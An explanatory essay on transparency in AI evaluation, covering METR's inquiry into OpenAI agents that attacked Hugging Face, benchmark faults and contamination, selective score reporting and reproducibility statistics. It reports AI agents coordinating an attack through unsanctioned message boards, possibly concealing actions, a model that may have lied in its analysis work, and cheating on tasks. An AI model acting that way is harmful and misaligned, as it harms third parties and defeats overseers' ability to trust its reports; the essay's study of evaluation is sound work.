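The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case because OpenAI was both the subject of the inquiry and the source of nearly all the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

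They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six in total. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
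- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions in an outline that METR had published for such investigations. The agreement excluded three topics in that outline: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

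About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't run it again to test their explanations. A reader who doubts those explanations can't run the model either, and also lacks the transcripts, which OpenAI holds.

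The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, but they could ask for more data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data it had received was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

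METR tested whether this larger collection was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimated that they covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself. This was a good check on OpenAI's selection of transcripts, although OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

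Even with the transcripts, a second team might reach different conclusions. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had lied. METR also couldn't repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full data during the third visit.

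#### Redactions

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. It also marked a place where OpenAI had removed information about how the internal model was trained and used.

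METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is useful because the investigators had seen the unredacted material. However, only they and OpenAI can check it, and a reader with a different question might consider other information important.

#### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the report, one critic argued that the agents had planned the attack before the period under investigation, and that the investigators should have asked OpenAI to extend the period and withdrawn if it refused. Another reader summarised the complaint as an accusation that OpenAI had given METR the least incriminating documents and that METR had helped with damage control.

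The criticism of the dates is partly right. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. According to METR, the agents created the main message board on July 8 and started the attack on July 11, so both events were in scope. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation could not examine that history, which may matter more for preventing another incident. METR acknowledges this in its report.

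The charge about the documents is weaker. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also provided further data on request and let the investigators analyse it faster. It then invited them back to study a broader selection, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to limit them to a favourable one. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public might have had only OpenAI's own account.

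METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot compare the drafts to see how much the changes mattered.

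### How IT security certification handles confidential reports

Other industries also have to publish conclusions that rest on confidential evidence. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a laboratory tests the product and writes detailed reports. A separate certification body reviews these reports and publishes a shorter certification report.

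The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Evaluation and Certification* (2021) describes how this works in Sweden. A sponsor, who may also be the product's developer, pays for the process and hires a licensed laboratory. The laboratory writes a series of reports, each covering part of the evaluation, and sends them to the certification body with the underlying evidence. The sponsor and the developer receive copies, but the public does not.

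An official called a certifier examines every report in the reader's place. The certifier checks that the work is technically sound and follows the standard's published methodology. The certifier can also use the evidence to verify the laboratory's conclusions, and the laboratory must respond to each problem the certifier raises. For products evaluated at level 3 or above on the standard's scale of rigour, the certifier normally also watches the laboratory's tests and can join its visits to the developer.

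The laboratory then combines its findings in a final report, which the certifier also reviews. The certifier uses that report to write the public one and sends a draft to the sponsor, who identifies anything unsuitable for release. The certifier warns the sponsor if a requested change might break the scheme's rules or prevent other countries from recognising the certificate.

The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security also needs a legal ground to keep a document secret, such as national security or the protection of a private party's economic circumstances. The sponsor must keep a copy of the product and the evidence for at least five years. This material must be complete enough for someone to retrace and confirm the evaluation, and the sponsor must provide it within seven working days if the certification body asks for it. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to preserve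 the tested checkpoint.

The system has a serious weakness as a model for AI evaluation: it mainly produces favorable results. The laboratory asks the developer to fix problems with the evidence that would otherwise lead to a failing verdict. The certification body issues a certificate only for a pass, and the sponsor can cancel at any time. This may suit a buyer who wants a list of approved products, but when an AI model is already in use, the public has more need to know if it fails.

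Certifiers also judge a laboratory's work against a detailed common methodology, whereas a certifier for frontier AI would have no equally settled standard. Readers would still have to trust the certifier, but at least someone other than the evaluator and the developer would have seen the evidence.

### Who will see the reports under current rules

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers send the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees such models, reports on their models' risks. They include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, although the Commission also has legal powers to request documents. Developers publish a summary of their own report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove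 sensitive commercial information from it.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must commission an independent bias audit no more than a year before using such software, and publish a summary of the results on its website. The city's rules require the summary to include the number of applicants, each group's selection or scoring rate, and each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest group's. If the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. A reader can check that calculation but not the underlying records, because the law doesn't require the employer to publish them.

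The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring an auditor does not determine who will read the audit report.

Less is public about the US government's own testing of models before release. The Information reported that officials would not release details of the framework that governs this testing (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). As of early November, outsiders could therefore see neither the results nor the rules on who would see them.

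### Which parts of a report need to be secret

Developers and evaluators have three good reasons for confidentiality: trade secrets, security and candour.

A description of how a company trained a model, or long extracts of the model's raw reasoning, could help the company's competitors. If the company expected evaluators to publish such material, it might not let them see it, so evaluators with more freedom to publish could have less to report.

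Publication can also help attackers. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, and instructions for making a weapon may be dangerous indefinitely. Secrecy can protect other companies too. METR left some of OpenAI's search terms out of its report because they named other companies' services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

Candour matters because much of this cooperation is voluntary. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who might have been more guarded if they had expected their names and words to be made public. Protecting candour is a good reason to withhold researchers' names, but it can also become an excuse for withholding the findings they helped to establish, to spare the company embarrassment.

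These reasons apply to some parts of a report much more than others:

| Part of the report | Is there a good reason to withhold it? | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and internal systems | Often, to protect trade secrets | A note that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions |
| Working jailbreaks and dangerous instructions | Yes, for security, but sometimes only until a fix | The success rate and the effort required |
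| Raw model reasoning | Sometimes, to protect trade secrets | A sample, plus marked paraphrases |
| Interviews with staff | Sometimes, to encourage candour | The findings, without names |
| Model version, access, time and budget | Rarely | The information itself, with a code name for an unreleased model |
| Who set the scope, who paid and who could change the text | Hardly ever | The information itself |
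| The main conclusion | Rarely, though a security flaw may justify a delay | The conclusion, including any failure |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. It also recommends that reports let other evaluators replicate the evaluation or its methods where feasible. Under that default, a developer would have to justify each omission, whereas OpenAI's contract terms require an evaluator to get permission for each publication.

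Before the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the investigation's general scope and terms. Other contracts could include the same permission without exposing a trade secret or a security flaw. They could also guarantee the evaluator's right to say that the developer removed something and whether the omission affects the conclusions. A reader of the software-repair report would then at least know whether the developer had cut a passage that cast doubt on the score of 83.

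## Undisclosed test data and unreported results

An evaluator could publish its harness, its budget and its contract and still keep the 100 software-repair tasks private. If it released the tasks, other people could check them for mistakes. But developers could also train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and those models' scores would partly measure memorization.

Results can also go unreported. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score, readers will probably overestimate the model, even if every detail of the published test is correct.

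### Reasons to withhold test questions

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's 2026 guidance, published by ISED, describes three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- Hazardous questions and answers, such as details of how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators can share these with vetted recipients who need them. For everyone else, they should describe how they built and validated the set, and provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples.
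- Successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Evaluators can send the methods securely to the developer or a government institute, and give the public a general description that wouldn't help an attacker.
- Ordinary questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators should publish some of these and hold back the rest.

The risk of contamination ends when evaluators retire a test, so it can't justify permanent secrecy, but the danger from hazardous questions remains. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that both worries may discourage developers from giving examples of the chemistry and biology questions they use.

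OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination in three models, which researchers had GPT-5 question about the benchmark's tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

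Keeping questions off the internet reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the questions still reach the developer through its API. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that even with a contract and a promise to log nothing, private questions could accidentally leak into a later training run. It proposes running the test in a secure enclave, isolated hardware that hides the questions from the developer.

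### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests used to grade its repair. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

The February 2026 audit covered the 138 of those 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the whole benchmark). The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that pass incorrect fixes, since it left out the tasks that o3 appeared to solve every time.

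The most common fault was a test that accepted only one solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem but names the function something else fails. Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. In one case, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

A model that repaired everything correctly but had not been trained on the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly linked it to a later version of the software. The faulty tests therefore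 gave an advantage to models that had been trained on the answers.

OpenAI had a reason to look for these faults, because its models were losing points, and it could look because it had the tests. If another organisation had kept the tests private, OpenAI would have seen only a disappointing score. That organisation could have run the same audit, but it would have had less reason to suspect its own tests.

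The substitutes that ISED recommends would probably not have revealed the problem. A description of how OpenAI validated the set would have mentioned three independent expert reviews for each task, which sounds reassuring. Synthetic examples might not have had the real tasks' faults.

Still, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find errors quickly. The audit appeared 18 months after the benchmark, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. Dan and colleagues, as described earlier, repaired or discarded 480. Because the tasks are public, outsiders can investigate why the counts differ. OpenAI reported no audit of the part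 of SWE-Bench Pro that draws on private code.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has been mostly private since Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and OpenAI's funding of the project became public only when the company announced o3's record score that December.

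In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about.

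#### Two scores for o3

OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when rival models solved about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the newly released version of o3, and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used. A TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana adds that the December model probably used more computing power than the released one.

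The difference in problem sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 290 problems included the earlier 180, a model that solved 45 of the 180 (25%) would have scored at least 15.5% (45 of 290) on the larger set, even if it failed every added problem. A drop from 15.5% to 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other explanations are harder to tell apart without OpenAI's records.

OpenAI had disclosed the lower figure. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, pointed out that its announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He didn't know what the higher scores meant, but suggested that they could come from extreme amounts of computation, tools, a better harness or a majority vote among many answers.

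OpenAI had access to the solutions, so o3 may have been trained on them. The released model's score of 10% suggests that it hadn't memorised many, because repeating a remembered answer takes little computation. That score doesn't show whether the December version was trained on the solutions, and the holdout set wasn't ready in time to check.

Secrecy also makes an accurate score harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives the example of a rise from 30% to 60%, which could mean either that the model had started doing research-level mathematics or that more of the problems had turned out to be unexpectedly simple. Readers would need to see the problems to tell which.

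#### Corrections since then

Epoch AI has since changed both the test and the procedure. It added Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, and published two of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the other 48 problems and their solutions, and that Epoch AI holds out the remaining 20. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, so scores from before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

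In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its automatic grading of one private Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI had saved the models' answers, so it could regrade them without running the models again, and it found that five model configurations had solved the problem.

A much larger correction followed. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems after human review. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to an Epoch AI post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

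The owner of a private test can find and report its errors, as Epoch AI did. This took Epoch AI 19 months, about as long as OpenAI took to audit its public benchmark. Unlike with the public benchmark, outsiders can't check most of Epoch AI's corrections or look for errors it missed, because they can read only 12 of the 338 remaining problems. OpenAI can read many more because it still has exclusive access to part of the set.

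### The best of several variants

Even a flawless private test can mislead readers if they see only some of the results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that closed benchmarks don't stop developers from testing privately and disclosing only favourable scores.

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all exactly as good at software repair as the one in the invented case. Each has 16 tasks that could go either way and an expected score of 83. A single variant has about a 10.5% chance of scoring 86 or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is 1 − 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 67%. If the developer publishes only the best score, readers will usually see 86 or higher for a model whose average is 83.

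When scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected gain depends only on the number of variants and the standard deviation. The table shows this gain for the repair tasks, where the standard deviation is 2, and for a leaderboard score with a standard error of 10 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain of the best (standard deviations) | Best repair score, on average | Gain on the leaderboard (points) |
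|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 84 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 87 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 87 | 22 |

#### Chatbot Arena

The leaderboard column is based on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a popular website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The developers could then publish the best variant's score and leave the others unreported.

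Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which had its own reputation to defend, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It also said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so they differed by no more than one would expect from chance.

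This is correct, but it doesn't answer the main objection, which is that a developer that picks the higher of two scores benefits from chance. The 17-point gap shows roughly how large that benefit can be. A 17-point lead is small, since it means voters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 52% of the time, but it can still change a model's rank.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible for equally good variants. It would correspond to a standard error of about 5 points in the table's calculation, and more votes make a score more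 precise.

LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the winning variant's score is 20 points too high by luck after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce the error to about 7 points. When the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, and LMArena considers it useful to help developers find their best model.

However, customers may not get the variant that wins votes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. The platform then added the version that Meta had released.

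Selective reporting may be less common elsewhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score with their estimated abilities on benchmarks for which none had. If developers were training for particular tests or hiding bad results, their models should look better on the benchmarks with published scores. The study found no statistically significant evidence of this. But the division is coarse, because a single score from one company put a benchmark in the published group.

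#### Later changes to the policy

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses much of the statistical problem. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Developers who offer a model on Arena shortly before its official release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the release version.

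Arena's policy does less about unreported results. Developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on simultaneous private variants, such as three per developer. Arena has adopted neither proposal for unreleased models. For public models, by contrast, nobody can stop a test once it starts, and Arena will publish the score.

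Evaluators can make the same commitment in their contracts. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and says it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. An evaluator testing unreleased models could at least report how many variants it tested, so that readers could judge how much of the best variant's score might be due to chance.

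### Partial release, delayed release and fresh questions

Publishing some of the questions lets readers judge their style and difficulty. Even a small sample can expose a high error rate, but only if the evaluator chooses it at random and qualified people check it. If 42% of a test's problems have errors, the chance that 12 randomly chosen problems are all sound is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained an error, and several models had given the right answer to the incorrect version.

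ISED suggests that evaluators compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest contamination, provided the two sets are equally difficult. But developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of the questions to reduce the risk substantially, which leaves fewer for outsiders to check.

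Another compromise is to publish the whole test after using it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) proposes ArxivRoll, a system that creates a new private test for each round and releases it afterward. Readers could then find an unfair test or a wrong answer. If the evaluator also released the outcome for each question, they could correct the old scores. A digital fingerprint (hash) of the answers, published in advance, would show whether anyone had changed them. But if a company decides to release a model in June because of a faulty test, a correction in December may come too late.

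Delayed release also requires evaluators to keep writing new questions, because rewording old ones doesn't seem to work. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a study that tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark on five sets of questions and ten models. None of the methods that preserved the questions' meaning made the benchmark significantly more resistant to contamination across all five sets. New questions also don't stop agents from finding answers online during the test, which *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns can inflate scores even on benchmarks that were uncontaminated when they were built.

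The First Proof project shows how much work it can take to test models on fresh questions. For its second round, in June 2026, it gave publicly available models ten mathematics problems they hadn't seen. Thirty mathematicians spent two days refereeing the answers, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and the organisers published a 36-page report. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10. With only ten problems, a difference of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance. The rounds are also hard to compare, because the second allowed problems with longer solutions than the first.

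In mathematics, evaluators can sometimes avoid secret answers by asking questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI has assembled 68 such problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI can publish the questions safely because there is no answer key to leak, and anyone can check a proposed proof. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and once a solution is public, that problem is much less useful for testing later models. The method would be hard to apply to questions such as whether a chatbot gives good medical advice, because a computer can't verify the answers.

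### Blind testing by a neutral body

A public body can hold the test data instead of the developer or a commercial evaluator. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which tests models on data their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images or video for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part in the programme. Researchers can contribute original data and tasks, and NIST will test leading models on them and report how they compare. Developers can submit models, which NIST will test on its growing collection of tasks. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks.

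The programme has the advantage that NIST sells no competing model and scores every model on the same data by the same criteria. Developers also can't buy access to the answers, as OpenAI in effect did with FrontierMath.

But NIST could still make mistakes that outsiders can't see. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that with private benchmarks, the curator alone controls access, updates and scoring. This applies to a public agency too. AITE has a partial safeguard because the researchers who contribute a dataset also know its contents and may notice if the results look wrong. They may be less likely to notice errors in their own answer key.

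AITE is also still narrow. NIST cautions that early results may not predict performance in other applications, and the first tasks don't cover the dangerous capabilities that METR and UK AISI investigate. If NIST later accepted software tasks, the evaluator in the invented case could contribute its 100 repair tasks and ask NIST to test the same model. A second organisation would then have tried to reproduce the score of 83 while the tasks stayed private.

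## Repeated testing by the same evaluator

It would be unusual for NIST to also score the software-repair model, because for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, only one party has ever reported a score. An evaluator with a surprising result can more easily rerun the test itself than get another party to run it. But if the evaluator's scoring script passes faulty repairs, it probably does so in every run, so ten scores near 83 would be weaker confirmation than they seem.

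### Two kinds of error

Industrial laboratories have the same problem. When several of them test samples of one material, their results usually differ more than repeated results from one laboratory. The international standard for measuring these differences is ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*. It describes repeatability, where nothing about the test changes, as a method's minimum variability, and reproducibility, where the laboratory and its equipment change, as the maximum.

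The standard's basic model is

y = m + B + e

where y is one test result and m is the average that all laboratories would get with the method. B is the amount by which one laboratory tends to differ from that average, and e is the random error of a single run. For AI, the laboratories are evaluators. If the method has no error that all evaluators share, m is the true value.

The spread of B between evaluators has standard deviation σ_L, and the spread of e between runs has standard deviation σ_r. When one evaluator averages n runs, the random errors partly cancel out, but B is the same every time. The variance of the average is therefore

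σ_L² + σ_r²/n

Suppose σ_r is 2 points, as calculated earlier for the repair tasks, and σ_L is 5.

| Tests | Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run by one evaluator | √(25 + 4) | 5.4 |
| Ten runs by one evaluator | √(25 + 0.4) | 5.0 |
| 1,000 runs by one evaluator | √(25 + 0.004) | 5.0 |
| One run by each of four evaluators | √((25 + 4)/4) | 2.7 |

An evaluator that used only the spread across its own ten runs would calculate a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.6 points, about an eighth of the actual one.

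The model also helps when one evaluator gets 83 and another gets 71. Two runs by the same evaluator should be within 1.96 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.5 points of each other 95% of the time, so a gap of 12 would mean something had gone wrong. For single runs by two different evaluators, the limit is 1.96 × √2 × 5.4 ≈ 15 points, so a gap of 12 is unremarkable.

An extra evaluator costs much more than an extra run, because it needs its own harness, staff and access to the model. But even if an extra evaluator cost as much as 25 runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision would be for each evaluator to do only (σ_r/σ_L) × √25 = 2 runs, where σ_r is the standard deviation between runs by the same evaluator and σ_L is the standard deviation between evaluators.

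### What the model assumes

Standards Malaysia's edition of the standard (2002), which is identical to ISO's 1994 text, assumes that all the laboratories follow one fully documented method, that their run-to-run error is about the same size, and that B stays constant while a laboratory repeats a test. Ideally, the organisers pick the laboratories at random from all those that use the method, since volunteers may be unrepresentative, and don't rely only on specialists or on the laboratories that developed the method.

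AI evaluation meets few of these conditions. Evaluators seldom share a fully documented method, and there are too few of them to sample at random. The formula is still useful for seeing which errors more runs can reduce, but a figure such as 5.0 is not exact.

The calculation also assumes that the four evaluators' errors are independent, which may not be true if they all use the same harness or the same language model as a judge. If the evaluator effects had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be √(25 × (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 + 1) ≈ 4.1 points instead of 2.7.

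An error that every evaluator shares becomes part of m, so comparing evaluators can't reveal it. The standard's example is a chemical method that consistently fails to extract all the sulphur from a sample.

### How much results vary from run to run

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured run-to-run variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. The results varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero where possible, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences and the number of other users on the provider's servers.

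For each task, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged this over all tasks. The average is 1 if each task has runs that all succeed or all fail, and 0 if the model succeeds half the time on every task.

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in consistency. The model in the invented case always solves 75 tasks, always fails nine and has an even chance of solving the other 16, so its consistency is 0.84. A model with an 83% chance of solving every task would also score 83 on average, but its consistency would be 0.66² ≈ 0.44. Users could learn which tasks not to give the first model, but the second could fail at any task.

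Consistency was low for all 15 models, and it had improved little in two years even though accuracy had risen. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

A single run can therefore be misleading. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement in its benchmark guidance instead of optional. This is good advice, and the pattern of failures across runs is also informative. But extra runs reduce only the σ_r part of the error. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

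Their study also involved two errors that more runs would not have exposed. Other researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and a wrong answer key gives a wrong mark in all five runs. The Princeton team therefore used only the other 26 tasks, and accuracy was significantly higher on those. The team made the second error themselves, in how an earlier version of their paper calculated outcome consistency, and the paper thanks four readers for spotting it.

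### What an evaluator's runs have in common

When an evaluator repeats a test, it normally uses the same harness, tasks and scorer. If the harness gives the model too few tokens, the score will be too low every time.

The runs also share an analysis, so further runs would repeat any mistake in it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can at least look for such mistakes.

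Repeated tests also share the judgement of the evaluator's staff. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, and reviewers who took a lenient view once would presumably do so again. The terms of access can carry over too. If the developer supplies an early checkpoint, every repeat measures that checkpoint, even if customers later get a different version.

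Two organisations can also seem to have confirmed a result when one has copied it from the other. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the figures alongside other benchmarks, but Epoch AI takes the figures directly from METR, so the same number on both websites comes from only one measurement.

#### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator may depend on the developer for access to its next model, and sometimes for fees, which gives the evaluator a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the developer's favour. The pressure need not involve money. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried about discouraging future invitations. The same pressure would apply if the evaluator repeated its test. Adding evaluators doesn't solve this problem if they all depend on the same developer, because their errors would tend to be in the same direction.

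A developer could also end up with a favourable evaluator without pressuring anyone. Suppose it has four honest evaluators run the repair test once each and rehires the one that reports the highest score. With the figures used above, the chosen evaluator's B would average about 4.8 points in the developer's favour, and this advantage would recur in every later test. Ten more runs by that evaluator would make the score look more reliable without removing any of the bias. If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, the developer couldn't select them this way.

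### The international joint tests

The closest thing in AI to an interlaboratory comparison is a series of exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mainly wanted to improve their methods, so they published more about how they tested than about how their scores compared.

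| Published | Models | Who ran the tests | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | The US, the UK and Singapore | Prompts, token limits, and code for reading the answers |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Singapore in ten languages; Australia and Japan in one each; the UK for cybersecurity | Computing environment for the Australian and Japanese tests |
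| July 2025 | Anonymised models | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, Australia and the EU for cybersecurity | Settings that each site varied deliberately |

#### November 2024

In the first exercise, all three institutes tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

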